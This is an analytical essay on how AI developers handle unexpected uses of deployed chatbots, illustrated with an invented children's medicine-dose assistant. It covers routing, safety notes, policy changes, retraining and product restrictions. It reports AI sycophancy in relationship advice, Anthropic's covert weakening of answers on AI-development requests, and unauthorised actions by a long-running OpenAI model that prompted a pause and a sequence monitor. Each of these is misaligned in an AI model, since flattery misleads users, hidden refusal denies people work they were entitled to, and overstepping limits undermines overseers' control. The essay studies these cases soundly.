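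OpenAI began testing this kind of routing in ChatGPT in September 2025. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said that messages on sensitive and emotional topics might go to a reasoning model or a version of GPT-5 designed for such topics. The switch applied to single messages, and ChatGPT would name the active model if asked. The Decoder pointed out that OpenAI had first described the measure as being for moments of "acute distress". The wider definition covers many more people who are in no danger.

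TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* reports that users mainly complained that they could not turn the routing off and that it was unclear when it happened. Some were paying for a particular model. Such complaints are predictable when routing has low precision, because most people who notice the switch will not have needed it.

Anthropic's later design addresses most of these points. According to its help page, *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, users see a notice when the model changes and a label on the answer. They can report mistakes and turn off automatic switching, in which case a flagged request pauses the conversation. Organisations with a legitimate need can apply for verified access with fewer restrictions. The classifiers also check files, search results and stored memory, so text that the user never typed can cause a switch.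 If the flagged request stays in the conversation, switching back to the original model may trigger the classifier again.

At launch, Anthropic's Fable 5 deliberately gave weaker help with requests about developing advanced language models, without telling users. Fortune (2026) reported Anthropic's estimate that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic. After an outcry, the company made the safeguard visible and admitted that it had "made the wrong tradeoff" (Willison, *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*). Hidden weakening would be indefensible for questions about medicine doses, because a caregiver who does not know that an answer is worse than usual has no reason to check it.

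### Carrying context between conversations

A classifier or router that sees one conversation at a time will miss a danger spread over two. To address this, OpenAI trained ChatGPT to use short notes, called safety summaries, written by a model trained for safety reasoning. OpenAI says it keeps the notes for a limited time, uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern, and does not use them for general personalisation. They currently cover suicide, self-harm and harm to others. Because training ChatGPT to use the notes also changed the main model, outsiders cannot tell how much of the 39% and 52% improvements in safe responses came from the notes themselves.

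In more than 4,000 evaluations by OpenAI, the notes averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety and 4.34 for factual accuracy. The lower score matters because an error in a note can affect every later conversation that uses it. OpenAI does not say what kinds of error lowered the accuracy score. In ordinary chats, users showed no meaningful preference between answers written with and without the notes, which suggests that the notes seldom disrupt conversations where they are not needed.

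If the invented company's assistant kept a note about the bedtime cold remedy, it could warn a caregiver who asks about fever medicine in a new conversation that both products contain the same ingredient. The pharmacist would have to decide how long the note stays useful, probably a day or so. In a family with two children, a note about the wrong child could make the assistant withhold a safe dose or calculate one from the wrong weight. The notes would also contain children's health information, which is a good reason to delete them quickly.

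### Rewriting the policy

A policy states what users may do, how the model should answer, or what staff should do about a violation. A classifier only helps to find the relevant conversations, and either can fail while the other works. In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system flagged the ChatGPT account of a person who, more than seven months later, killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI said in a letter to Canada's AI minister that reviewers had banned the account but had not told the police, because they saw no credible and imminent planning, the company's threshold for a referral.

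The existing classifier had found the account, so a more accurate one would have made no difference. OpenAI instead made its threshold for police referrals more flexible, on advice from experts in mental health, behaviour and law enforcement, according to Global News. The Logic reported that OpenAI told the Canadian government it would refer the same account under its new protocol. The drawback of a lower threshold is that police will receive reports about more people who were never going to hurt anyone.

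Anthropic's 2025 revision of its usage policy is a clearer case of rules changing in response to use. Anthropic said the changes reflected the "growing capabilities and evolving usage" of its products, and listed user feedback and enforcement priorities among the reasons. Neowin's *Anthropic updates policy to tackle new agentic AI risks* notes that the changes followed a company report on misuse that included malware and cyber attacks. The new policy had a section on agents and prohibited breaking into computers and networks, but still allowed people to look for security flaws with the owner's consent. It also relaxed the rules on political content. Anthropic published the policy in August and it took effect a month later. This was much slower than changing a classifier threshold, but it gave honest users time to adapt.

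The invented company would gain little from changing its usage policy. Few caregivers would read it, and forbidding questions about doses would make worried parents break the rules without improving the answers. The company would gain more from revising its standard for the assistant's answers. In 2025, for example, OpenAI amended its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave, adding that they should avoid affirming ungrounded beliefs that may be linked to distress.

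The company's new rule might require the assistant to ask for the strength of the medicine before it recommends a volume. Staff can add this to the assistant's standing instructions the same day, but they still have to test whether the model follows it. They also have to update the grader's instructions and regrade the old conversations. An answer that gave "5 ml" without asking for the strength may have passed under the old standard but would fail under the new one, so the measured failure rate could rise on the day of the change even though caregivers were getting the same answers.

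## Retraining the model for the new use

Routing and blocking help only with the conversations that a classifier catches. Retraining changes the model's answers, so it could also improve the 2,000 conversations about doses that the invented company's classifier misses each week. But it takes longer, and it can alter answers to questions unrelated to the new use. OpenAI retrained ChatGPT in 2025 for conversations with people in distress, and Anthropic later retrained Claude to give better advice about relationships. *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) describes the work on Claude, from the first analysis of traffic to the test of the new models.

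### Choosing which advice to fix

Anthropic drew a random sample of 1 million conversations from March and April 2026 and filtered it for unique users, which left about 639,000. A classifier then identified 37,657 of these, about 6%, in which people asked what they should do in their own lives, such as whether to take a job. It excluded requests for facts or general opinions. Over three-quarters of the identified conversations concerned health (27%), careers (26%), relationships (12%) or money (11%).

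A second classifier measured sycophancy, the tendency of AI models to tell people what they want to hear. It checked whether Claude would disagree, held its position when challenged, praised ideas only as much as they deserved, and spoke frankly. It detected sycophancy in 9% of all guidance conversations and in 25% of those about relationships. Often Claude agreed that the other person was in the wrong after hearing only the user's account. In other conversations, Claude helped the user read romantic interest into ordinary friendliness.

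The sycophancy rate for spirituality was even higher, at 38%, but Anthropic chose relationships because that domain had the largest number of sycophantic conversations. Relationships made up 12% of the sample, or about 4,500 conversations. A quarter of those, about 1,130, were sycophantic, which is a third of all the sycophantic conversations in the sample. Spirituality would have needed to make up about 8% of the sample to match that number.

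Choosing by volume makes sense if a failure does about as much harm in one domain as in another. There was some evidence that bad relationship advice does harm. Live Science's *AI for breakup texts* reports an experiment by Myra Cheng and colleagues, published in *Science* in March 2026, in which more than 2,400 people chatted with sycophantic and non-sycophantic models. Those who received sycophantic advice about a personal conflict became more convinced that they were right. Anthropic's earlier study, *Disempowerment patterns in real-world AI usage* (2026), looked for conversations that could undermine people's judgement, and relationships were among the topics with the highest rates of such conversations.

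A ranking by sycophancy can still miss more dangerous failures, because a frank answer can give the wrong drug dose. Anthropic also found that people asked Claude about medication doses and infant care, and that some said they could not reach or afford a professional. Anthropic said it planned separate evaluations for such high-stakes questions.

### Finding the cause

Anthropic's staff next looked for what made relationship advice worse. They found that users pushed back against Claude in 21% of relationship conversations, compared with an average of 15% in the other domains. Across all the guidance conversations, the sycophancy rate was 18% when users pushed back and 9% when they did not. Anthropic thinks this happens because training Claude to be helpful and empathetic makes it hard for the model to stay neutral when it has only one side of the story and the user objects to its answer.

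The extra pushback explains very little of the difference between domains. Users pushed back 6 percentage points more often about relationships, and conversations with pushback had a sycophancy rate 9 points higher, which accounts for about half a point of the gap (0.06 × 0.09 = 0.0054). The full gap is about 18 points, since the average rate outside relationships must have been about 7%. Pushback may affect relationship advice more than other advice, but Anthropic gives no separate figure. If it doubled the rate there, as it did overall, relationship conversations without pushback would still have a rate of about 21%. Conversations with pushback are also probably longer, which gives Claude more chances to be sycophantic.

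Much of the problem may therefore lie in the first answer. Infobae's *Uno de cada siete chats de ChatGPT pide consejos de vida* (2026) describes an internal OpenAI document, obtained by the *New York Times*, that lists similar faults in ChatGPT. The chatbot began analysing situations before it had enough context, and gave firm answers to unanswerable questions, such as whether a partner will fall in love with the user again. Both faults can appear without the user arguing. A spokeswoman said OpenAI had worked with mental-health experts to build a test of how new versions handle difficult relationship questions.

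### From the diagnosis to training data

Anthropic's staff identified the kinds of pushback that tended to make Claude sycophantic, such as criticising its first assessment or supplying a lot of one-sided detail, and used them to create synthetic relationship scenarios. Claude wrote two responses to each scenario, and a separate copy of Claude graded how well they followed *Claude's Constitution*, which describes the values and behaviour Anthropic wants Claude to have. Anthropic does not explain how it used the grades. The usual method is to train the model to be more likely to produce the response with the better grade.

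Users' approval would have been a poor substitute for the written standard, because training on it would have rewarded the sycophancy the developer wanted to remove. In Cheng's experiment, people trusted the sycophantic answers more and were more inclined to return to the model that gave them, yet they rated the sycophantic and non-sycophantic models as equally objective.

A model grader has its own weaknesses. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), which investigates where sycophancy comes from, recommends auditing the rubrics that automated judges use. A grader may also fail to follow the standard it applies. *SpecEval* (2025) used language models to judge 16 models against their developers' published standards, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 84% on its developer's constitution at the time. If the grader and the model being trained share a blind spot, training will leave it in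 place or make it worse.

The invented company could copy the method fairly easily. It would write scenarios based on the pharmacist's three hypotheses, have the model answer each one twice, and reward the better answer. When the father types "how much for 22", the better answer is to ask whether he means pounds. Grading would also be easier for the company than for Anthropic, because doses can be checked by a program, which isn't possible for advice about a quarrel.

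### The stress test

Anthropic tested the new models on real conversations that users had shared through the feedback button under each answer. Anthropic used its analysis tool to find conversations about personal guidance in which earlier versions of Claude had been sycophantic. Staff then used a technique called prefilling, in which they gave a new model part of each conversation and the model read the earlier answers as its own. The model wrote the next answer, and a grader checked it for sycophancy.

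Prefilling is meant to make the test hard. Claude tends to stay consistent within a conversation, so after several flattering answers it is inclined to give another. Anthropic compares this to steering a ship that is already moving.

Claude Opus 4.7 gave sycophantic answers about relationships half as often as its predecessor, Opus 4.6. Opus 4.7 and the more capable Mythos Preview also improved across guidance as a whole. In one conversation, a user asked whether their text messages were anxious and clingy. The older Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its answer when the user objected. Opus 4.7 said the texts were not clingy but pointed out that the user had described anxious thoughts throughout the conversation.

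The halving was measured on this test and doesn't show that the 25% rate in live conversations fell to 12.5%. The test begins with a model that has already flattered the user several times, which most users never encounter at the start of a conversation. The new training could have taught Claude to recover from a bad start without making bad starts less common, or made them less common without teaching it to recover.

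### Other explanations for the improvement

Anthropic acknowledges that it cannot tell how much the new training data contributed. Many things change between model generations, and the company did not report on a version of Opus 4.7 trained without the relationship scenarios, which would have been the most direct comparison.

The improvement in other domains makes the cause harder to identify. Anthropic describes it as generalisation, meaning that Claude applied what it learned from the relationship scenarios elsewhere. But an unrelated change that made the whole model less sycophantic would also have improved both relationship advice and other domains. A much larger improvement in relationship advice than in other domains would be better evidence that the targeted data worked.

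Opus 4.7 came out on 16 April 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* (2026), but the sample that is supposed to have shaped its training covers March and April. The later conversations came too late to influence the model, and some may have been with Opus 4.7 itself. Staff presumably worked from the earlier part of the sample or from a previous analysis that found the same pattern.

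The users who supplied the test conversations may be unusual too, because most people do not press a feedback button, and those who do may have had a very good or very bad experience. The Decoder's *"Daddy", "Master", "Guru"* reports that the people affected in Anthropic's earlier study at first rated the conversations positively. A test set made only from complaints would therefore miss many of the worst cases. Anthropic reduced this problem by accepting both positive and negative feedback, but it could not include harmful conversations that nobody rated.

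Another Claude model, Sonnet 4.5, did the grading. Staff adjusted the model's instructions and checked a small subset of the results by hand, using conversations that users had allowed them to read. Outside researchers could provide a stronger check. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) describes a pilot with groups from Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. A similar arrangement could let outsiders grade the stress test.

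Other tests of Opus 4.7 were less encouraging. *Anthropic says Claude Opus 4.7 has a 92% honesty rate, less sycophancy* (2026) reports that Anthropic's expert red-teamers found the model prone to "sycophantic agreement under pushback", which the new scenarios targeted. In conversations simulated with Petri, the model scored very similarly to earlier Claude models on sycophancy. Petri covers a much wider range of situations and combines how often a behaviour occurs with how severe it is, so it could miss an improvement in one kind of advice. Still, the halved rate is best read as progress on one kind of conversation, and the model's general tendency to give in under pressure may have changed much less.

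### Does narrow training generalise?

Small experiments show that targeted training can work very well or hardly at all. In one test, *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) trained a small model on true/false questions. Each question appeared with and without a user's opinion, and the target was always the correct answer. Sycophancy fell from 24% to 1% on 100 new questions of the same type. *BrokenMath* (2025) measured how often models try to prove a false theorem because the user has presented it as true. It also trained a model on examples from a pool of 13,000, with 90% of the training examples aimed at this fault. The rate fell only from 55.6% to 51.0%.

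The most likely reason for the difference is that the mathematics task was harder. The small model already got most of the true/false questions right, so it mainly had to learn not to defer to the user. The mathematics model also had to notice a flaw in a plausible theorem, which a greater willingness to disagree would not help it do.

The same distinction matters for the caregivers. If the assistant calculates the dose correctly when given the syrup's strength, a few thousand varied examples might be enough to train it to ask for that information. If it gets a product's strength wrong, training it to ask more questions will not help, and the company would do better to let it look up the label.

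The company also has to test whether the retrained model asks about a medicine's strength in cases outside the training data. A model trained only on fever syrups might still fail to ask about the strength of an antihistamine. A good test would reserve several medicines for the sealed test set. It would also vary the form of the question, since a model can learn to recognise the style of the synthetic caregivers' questions instead of the danger.

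### Over-correction

Training a model not to defer to users can make it less likely to accept valid corrections. *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) tested this by giving models a valid correction from the user on 1,000 questions they had first answered wrongly. Models that had been through ordinary fine-tuning on anti-sycophancy data accepted only 27.4% to 46.7% of the corrections. Models trained with the study's own method, which rewards the model for reasoning its way to an answer, accepted 64.8% to 79.6%. If users are wrong in nearly every training example, a model can score well by learning to disagree, without learning to judge who is right.

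That could be dangerous for a caregiver. Suppose the assistant recommends 5 ml and the caregiver replies that her bottle is the stronger syrup. She is right, and the assistant should change its answer to 2 ml. If another caregiver insists that a double dose is fine because the fever is high, the assistant should keep its answer. The training data should include both kinds of objection, in roughly the proportions that occur in real use.

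Retraining can also over-correct in relationship advice. Infobae says that Anthropic adjusted its new models to keep a neutral stance, which is sensible when two people have quarrelled and Claude has heard from only one of them, but is unhelpful to someone whose partner is violent. The stress test cannot detect this over-correction because it contains only conversations in which an earlier Claude agreed too readily, so a model that contradicted everybody might do very well on it. Grading against the constitution gives some protection, since it also covers being helpful and respecting people's autonomy, but a developer should add conversations in which the user's account is well founded and check that the model still supports the user.

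Refusal rates can't replace that check, because a model can answer every question and still treat users' accounts with too much suspicion. Anthropic's system card for the later Claude Opus 5 reports that the model refused harmless requests less often than almost any other recent model, but that result doesn't measure how suspiciously it treated what users told it.

Retraining can also make answers on other subjects worse. Suppose the invented company's new model gives flawed answers to 1% of dose questions instead of 6%, which reduces the weekly number from 1,200 to 200. Suppose the retraining also raises the failure rate on ordinary health questions from 0.1% to 0.2%, perhaps because the assistant now asks adults for their weight when it should tell them to see a doctor. With 480,000 such conversations a week, flawed answers to ordinary health questions would rise from 480 to 960, bringing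 the weekly total to 1,160, above the limit of 1,000.

The company could easily overlook this. On its test set of 10,000 ordinary health questions, it would expect about 20 failures instead of 10, and chance alone would produce a gap that large about once in 15 comparisons. To be confident that the old answers had not got worse, it would need a test set perhaps five times bigger. The company therefore needs a large test set for the questions the model already answered well as much as it needs a good one for the new use.

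### When retraining is worth the delay

Retraining makes the most sense when the new use will last, the problem comes from the model's learned behavior, and faster measures leave too many failures. Here are the company's options, assuming retraining does no damage elsewhere. All figures are invented.

| Option | Ready in | Flawed dose answers a week | Dose conversations a week at which the limit of 520 is reached |
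|---|---|---|---|
| No change | – | 1,200 | 8,700 |
| Routing to a careful model | Days | 390 | 27,000 |
| Retraining | Ten weeks | 200 | 52,000 |

If the number of caregivers stays the same, routing would reduce the flawed answers given during the ten-week wait from about 12,000 to 3,900. Retraining would then prevent a further 190 a week, which may not justify the expense or the risk of making other answers worse. If the questions come mainly from a winter wave of fevers, the wave may be over before the new model is ready.

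The case for retraining is stronger if the number of dose questions grows. The retrained model fails less often, so the service could handle nearly twice as many of them within the same limit. Retraining would also let the company switch off the router, which mistakenly sends 49,900 unrelated conversations a week to a slower model.

The delay matters less if the company was already going to release a new model. Anthropic included its relationship scenarios in the training of its next models, so it did not need a separate release. But the fix then has to wait until the rest of the new model is ready, so a problem with the model's coding ability could delay safer answers for caregivers.

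Training data can also go out of date while a developer waits. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) points out that answers written by an older model may be worse than the new model's own, and may follow a standard that the developer has since changed. One method in the paper avoids old answers by asking the current model a neutral version of each question, then training it to give the same answer when the user states a preference. The invented company should likewise store its scenarios and marking rules and generate fresh answers for each new model. Answers written before the company required the assistant to ask for the medicine's strength would teach the new model the old mistake of not asking.

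Even a well-run retraining project may finish too late. If the number of caregivers' conversations grew by 5% a week, the routed service would exceed the limit of 520 flawed answers in the sixth week, about a month before the retrained model was ready. The company would need to narrow what the assistant answers during that month, or accept that its safety claim was false.

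## Restricting or pausing a product

A developer that cannot wait for a retrained model can restrict who may use the product, for what, for how long or with which tools, or it can pause the product altogether. Either step usually takes hours or days and works even when nobody yet knows how to improve the answers. However, some people lose a service they were using, including those who were getting good answers.

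### Withholding doses for the youngest children

At the invented company, children under two are the subject of 30% of the conversations in the cluster but 75% of its flawed dose answers.

| Child's age | Conversations a week | Flawed answers a week | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under two | 6,000 | 900 | 15% |
| Two or over | 14,000 | 300 | 2.1% |
| Whole cluster | 20,000 | 1,200 | 6% |

The assistant could stop giving numeric doses for children under two and refer their caregivers to a pharmacist or a telephone health line. It would still explain how to use a measuring syringe or when a fever needs a doctor. This restriction would leave 300 flawed dose answers a week. Adding the 480 flawed answers to ordinary health questions brings the total to 780, which is under the limit of 1,000. The restriction would also turn away 6,000 caregivers a week, 5,100 of whom would have received a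 sound answer. The company would withhold about six sound answers for each flawed one it prevented, compared with about 16 if it blocked the whole cluster.

The restriction could serve for the ten weeks until the retrained model is ready. If the number of caregivers grew by 5% a week, the assistant would be giving about 490 flawed dose answers a week by then, just within the 520 that the safety case leaves for them. But it would also be turning away nearly 9,800 caregivers a week.

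The company should check the failure rate for older children before relying on it. Of the 400 conversations staff reviewed, only 280 were about children aged two or over, and six of those contained a flawed answer. The 95% interval for the failure rate is 1.0% to 4.6%, or about 140 to 640 flawed answers a week, so the true number could be above 520. If staff reviewed 1,400 such conversations and found the same rate, the range would narrow to about 210 to 430 a week.

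The assistant also has to ask the child's age whenever the caregiver has not mentioned it. Some caregivers will realize that they can get a dose by saying the baby is two years old, and the assistant may then give one meant for a bigger child. If 5% of the 6,000 did this and half of them received a wrong dose, that would add 150 flawed answers a week, bringing the total to 930. The company can make caregivers less tempted to lie by explaining why it is withholding the dose and where they can get one quickly.

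### The main kinds of restriction

Developers can restrict much more than topics. Each option has its own means of enforcement and its own weak point.

| What the developer restricts | How it enforces the limit | How people get round it | Evidence that should lift it |
|---|---|---|---|
| User group | An age estimate, an identity check or a stated age | A false age or a borrowed account | The product passes tests written for that group |
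| Topic | A classifier or an instruction to the model | Rewording the question | The failure rate on that topic is below the agreed limit |
| Feature | Switching it off, or filtering what it produces | Another product surface that still offers it | Red-teamers cannot reproduce the harm on any surface |
| Session length | Counting turns, then clearing the conversation | Pasting the old conversation into a new one | Late answers in long conversations are as good as early ones |
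| Tools | Removing the model's permissions | A remaining tool that achieves the same result | The model completes long, realistic tasks without unauthorised actions |
| Region | Checking the user's apparent location | A VPN, which disguises the location | The local problem, such as unfamiliar medicine labels, no longer causes failures |
| Access tier | Requiring payment or an approved application | Paying, or sharing an account | A small release to other users shows no rise in misuse |

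The evidence for lifting a restriction has to address the concern that led to it. If the company stopped the assistant from giving doses because 15% of them were flawed, it needs to show a lower failure rate on the same kind of question. A fall in complaints would not be enough, since the assistant is no longer giving the doses that people complained about.

### Shorter conversations on Bing Chat

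In February 2023, Microsoft limited the length of conversations with Bing Chat, the chatbot in its search engine. The company had built it to help people search, but within a week of a limited launch some were using it for "social entertainment". Microsoft acknowledged in *The new Bing & Edge – Learning from our first week* that it had not fully envisioned this use. In sessions of 15 or more questions, the chatbot could become repetitive, or users could provoke it into answers Microsoft had not intended.

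Microsoft soon capped conversations at five turns a session and 50 a day, counting a question and its reply as one turn. After five turns, users had to clear the conversation before starting another because very long sessions could confuse the underlying model, according to Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge – Updates to Chat*. The session cap was a sensible response, but the daily cap made less sense because someone could still hold ten sessions of five turns.

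In Microsoft's usage data, the vast majority of people found their answers within five turns, and only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. This suggested that the limits would inconvenience few people, but people looking for a fact tend to finish quickly, so the figures are a poor measure of how the limits affected people who wanted to chat. Many users asked for longer conversations, and within five days Microsoft had raised the caps to six turns a session and 60 a day. Microsoft's *The new Bing and Edge – Increasing Limits on Chat Sessions* conceded that internal testing would not typically have found long chat sessions.

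Microsoft kept raising the caps in small steps. When the session limit reached 10, a Microsoft executive cited "steady progress with quality of experience" but gave no specifics, according to Neowin's *Bing Chat increases individual chat turns sessions from 8 to 10*. Tech Newsday's *Microsoft increases Bing Chat's session limit* (2023) reports that the session limit was 20 by the end of March, with 200 turns a day. That was above the 15 questions at which Microsoft had first seen trouble, so the cap alone could no longer prevent the trouble. Microsoft presumably thought other changes had made long conversations safer, but outsiders had no failure rate to check. In May, Microsoft (2023) removed the waitlist and opened Bing Chat to more people.

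Raising a limit in steps is a good way to lift a restriction, because the developer can stop at the first sign of trouble. This approach works best when the developer decides beforehand what counts as trouble.

### Excluding minors from Character.AI

Character.AI lets people chat with characters, many of them fictional, created by other users. In November 2025, it ended open-ended chat for under-18s. Nolan (2025) reports in *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits* that several lawsuits had accused the company of endangering children. The company had already tried parental controls and stricter content filters, according to The Week's *How do teens really use AI companions* (2026).

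Character.AI's stated reason makes the restriction hard to lift. SiliconANGLE (2025) quotes the company as mentioning questions about how open-ended chat might affect teenagers "even when content controls work perfectly". Testing for harmful answers cannot settle those questions, because a chatbot could pass every test and still keep a teenager up all night. The company would need evidence about the teenagers themselves, for instance from a study that followed their sleep, schoolwork and friendships over several months.

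To enforce the ban, Character.AI has to work out who is under 18. Neowin's *Character.AI to end open-ended chats for under-18s* reports that the company combined its own age model with outside tools such as Persona, an identity-checking service. According to The Verge's *Character.AI is banning minors from AI character chats*, the model estimates age partly from the kinds of characters a person chats with. SiliconANGLE put under-18s at about 10% of 20 million users, which leaves about 18 million adults. If the age model mistook 2% of them for minors, it would flag 360,000 adults.

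Age limits can also fail to keep minors out. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026), a study of young people's use of Character.AI, describes the platform's age limits as easy to evade by giving a false age, but its evidence that young people still get in is anecdotal.

Character.AI gave teenagers four weeks' notice before ending their access to open-ended chat on 25 November. It limited them to two hours a day at first and planned to reduce this until the cut-off. TechRadar's *Character.ai launches Stories to keep teens engaged* describes another feature the company launched, in which users choose how the characters and plot develop. Stories may replace some of the entertainment, but researchers writing in The Week regretted the loss of young people's more creative and playful experiments with the chatbots. Bloomberg's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot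 Issues* (2025) reports that child-safety advocates praised the ban, while others questioned the age checks and whether the ban would address the wider harms of chatbots.

In January 2026, Meta paused teenagers' access to its AI characters across all its apps while it developed a version for them. *Meta Pauses Teen Access to AI Characters* (Diallo, 2026) reports that the new characters will stick to topics such as education, sport and hobbies. A narrower product is easier to test than open-ended chat, but finishing it does not show that it is safe. Meta would still need to check that the characters stay on those topics when a teenager tries to talk about something else.

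### Payment and location limits on Grok

Grok is a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI that is also available on the social network X. Researchers had found it producing thousands of sexualised images an hour without the consent of the people shown, according to Nolan (2026). On 9 January 2026, xAI limited image generation to paying subscribers. According to Cyber Daily, X argued that this would help to hold people accountable if they abused the tool. Having to pay may deter some abusers, but the restriction does not in itself change what the tool will produce for subscribers.

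On 14 January, X announced that Grok would no longer edit images of real people to show them in revealing clothing, even for subscribers. DW reports that X also said it was blocking users from generating such images in places where they are illegal. The location block does not protect a woman if someone alters her picture in a country where such images are legal.

Pressure from governments had built up quickly. The Associated Press' *X says Grok, Musk's AI chatbot, is blocked from undressing images* (2026) mentions bans and warnings by some governments, and an investigation California announced the same day as X's new measures. A day later, The Washington Times (2026) noted multiple reports suggesting that the editing block was not yet working.

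A developer should test a restriction before announcing it. The invented company could ask 300 varied questions about doses for under-twos through each product surface, including the app, API and voice mode. If none of the 300 answers on one surface contained a numeric dose, the rule of three would put the leak rate there at no more than about 1%. Across all 6,000 weekly conversations, a 1% leak rate would mean 60 doses a week that the assistant should have withheld.

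### OpenAI's pause and the tests for restoring access

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a pause that affected only the company's own staff. OpenAI had given them limited, monitored access to a model designed to work on its own for very long periods. It paused access because the model took unauthorised actions of kinds that the existing pre-release tests had not covered.

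Many controls on AI assistants examine one action at a time. When a model works for hours or days, they can miss a series of steps that each look acceptable but together produce a result nobody would have approved. OpenAI therefore built a monitor that reviews the whole sequence. It can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether the work should continue. Leaving the decision to the user limits the damage from false alarms, but a user who wants the task finished may be too quick to let the model carry on.

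OpenAI also turned the failures it had seen into new tests. It found that models that did better on these tests also behaved more safely in real use, which is stronger support for the tests than high scores alone. One cause of the failures was that models became worse at retaining instructions during long tasks, so OpenAI trained the new model to retain them. It argues that tests should resemble real use in both the mix and the length of tasks. Tests built from incidents help match the length but, like any set of tests chosen to be hard, cannot be used to estimate how common the failures are.

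Before restoring access, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved, this time with the new safeguards. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all those they missed to be low severity. It then restored limited internal access and continued to monitor the model. The first version of the safeguards was deliberately conservative, and OpenAI has since tuned it to interrupt users less often. Several weeks after access resumed, OpenAI had seen no serious circumvention.

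The order of these steps is worth copying, but the published evidence is limited. OpenAI doesn't say how many incidents, replays or missed actions there were, and its own staff judged how severe the misses were. The record also covers only several weeks, for a model with limited access.

A replay is weaker evidence than it may appear. OpenAI acknowledges that the model does not always repeat its misbehaviour, because its behaviour varies and the reconstructed environment is imperfect. If an unchanged model misbehaved in one replay out of five, it would still get through five replays without incident about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33), and a developer would need 14 clean replays to bring that chance below 5%. The replayed incidents also shaped the safeguards, so a fairer test would include incidents that the engineers had not seen.

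### A numerical condition for lifting a restriction

The invented company can derive its own condition from the safety case. The 300 flawed answers about older children leave 220 of the allowed 520 for under-twos. With 6,000 conversations a week, that permits a failure rate of about 3.7%. If the company tests the retrained model on 300 fresh questions about under-twos, it should accept no more than four flawed answers, because four would put the top of the 95% interval at 3.4% and five would put it at 3.8%, above the limit. None of the answers should contain a dangerous overdose.

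If the model passes, the company could give numeric doses to one in ten of the affected caregivers and have pharmacists review all 600 conversations each week. If two weeks pass without a dangerous dose and the failure rate stays below 3.7%, it could increase the share to half. It should reimpose the restriction if either condition fails. A staged return also guards against problems that the test set missed, such as caregivers who say "nearly two" when asked for an age.

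The company should publish the condition for lifting the restriction, or at least tell affected users what it is waiting for. This makes it harder for the company to lift the restriction early just because the feature is popular.

### The harm of sudden withdrawal

A restriction can hurt people who have come to depend on what it removes. In February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika, an AI companion app, to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could access sexual content. The company strengthened its age checks and removed erotic role-play for users worldwide without warning them, after which companions responded to erotic messages with "let's change the subject".

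*Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) analysed 12,793 posts from Reddit forums about Replika. Negative posts rose from about 23 a day before the change to 141 a day after it. Posts mentioning mental-health problems rose from 4 of 3,072 (0.13%) to 63 of 9,721 (0.65%). The researchers also examined the same weeks in 2022, to check for a seasonal rise in negativity, and the response to a later Replika update. Neither comparison showed a similar increase.

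These checks make it likely that the change caused the surge in angry and unhappy posts. They don't show how many users it harmed, because upset people may be more likely to post and most users never post. De Freitas and colleagues acknowledge that the analysis of posts is correlational.

They also ran an experiment in which 320 users of companion apps imagined an update. When the update made the companion cold towards them, users rated how much they would mourn at 50.6 out of 100 on average. When the company also offered to bring back the old companion, the average was 39.0. Users whose companion stayed the same, with no such offer, averaged 8.5. The offer therefore reduced the expected harm but did not remove it. Reactions to a real update might be stronger or weaker.

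About seven weeks after the removal, Replika offered people who had signed up before February the choice to go back to the old behaviour. A developer that has restricted too much can do the same, unless the old behaviour was dangerous. The invented company, for example, could not responsibly let parents go back to the wrong doses.

The harm seems to depend on what the product meant to the user. De Freitas (2026), in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, reviews a comparison between the Replika change and OpenAI's move to GPT-5. Both produced a backlash, but Replika users expressed more sadness and a stronger sense of having lost someone. On both services, people who wrote about the chatbot as someone they were attached to more often showed signs of poor mental health in their posts. A developer planning a restriction could use its traffic analysis to estimate how many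 people use the product this way.

Teenagers reacted similarly to the Character.AI ban. WDEF's *Character.AI Bans Users Under 18, Sparking Teen Grief Over Lost AI Relationships* quotes one who cried for days and another who used the app for comfort when friends or a therapist were unavailable. Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026), in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, studied Reddit posts that a classifier had labelled as relevant to teenagers. Some users accepted limits on sexual content but objected to losing emotional support and creative role-play. One could no longer use an app to manage their mental health. Users wanted time to adjust and alternatives to the apps. One stopped using a platform because it had asked for face verification.

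The same study contains good reasons for restricting these products. One user told a chatbot that they were underage, and it continued to use sexual language. Another was giving up sleep, schoolwork and contact with people to use a companion almost every day. The most dependent users may also suffer most when access ends, so their distress does not prove that the restriction was a mistake. It is a reason to give notice, reduce access gradually and let people save their conversations.

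Most caregivers asking about medicine have no such attachment to the assistant, so a gradual reduction would mainly prolong the period in which it gives wrong doses. They need the number of a pharmacist or health line that is open when they ask. Before the restriction begins, the company could check that the lines are open overnight by calling them at three in the morning.

### Users who move to other services

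Restricted users can go to a less careful service. After Character.AI's ban, teenagers on Reddit pleaded for alternatives, and small developers tried to recruit them. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Meet the developers cashing in on AI intimacy* (2026) found that many companion sites required no verifiable proof of age and often only asked users to tick a box. Dennis Colley, who launched a site called HereHaven in January 2026, said he was trying to capitalise on people leaving Character.AI and described his core users as roughly 16 to 25.

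Some of these sites are worse for teenagers. One developer told users that their conversations were private while reading them himself. Another built a platform that let people connect models without safety guardrails, and he said most of the chats were romantic or sexual role-play.

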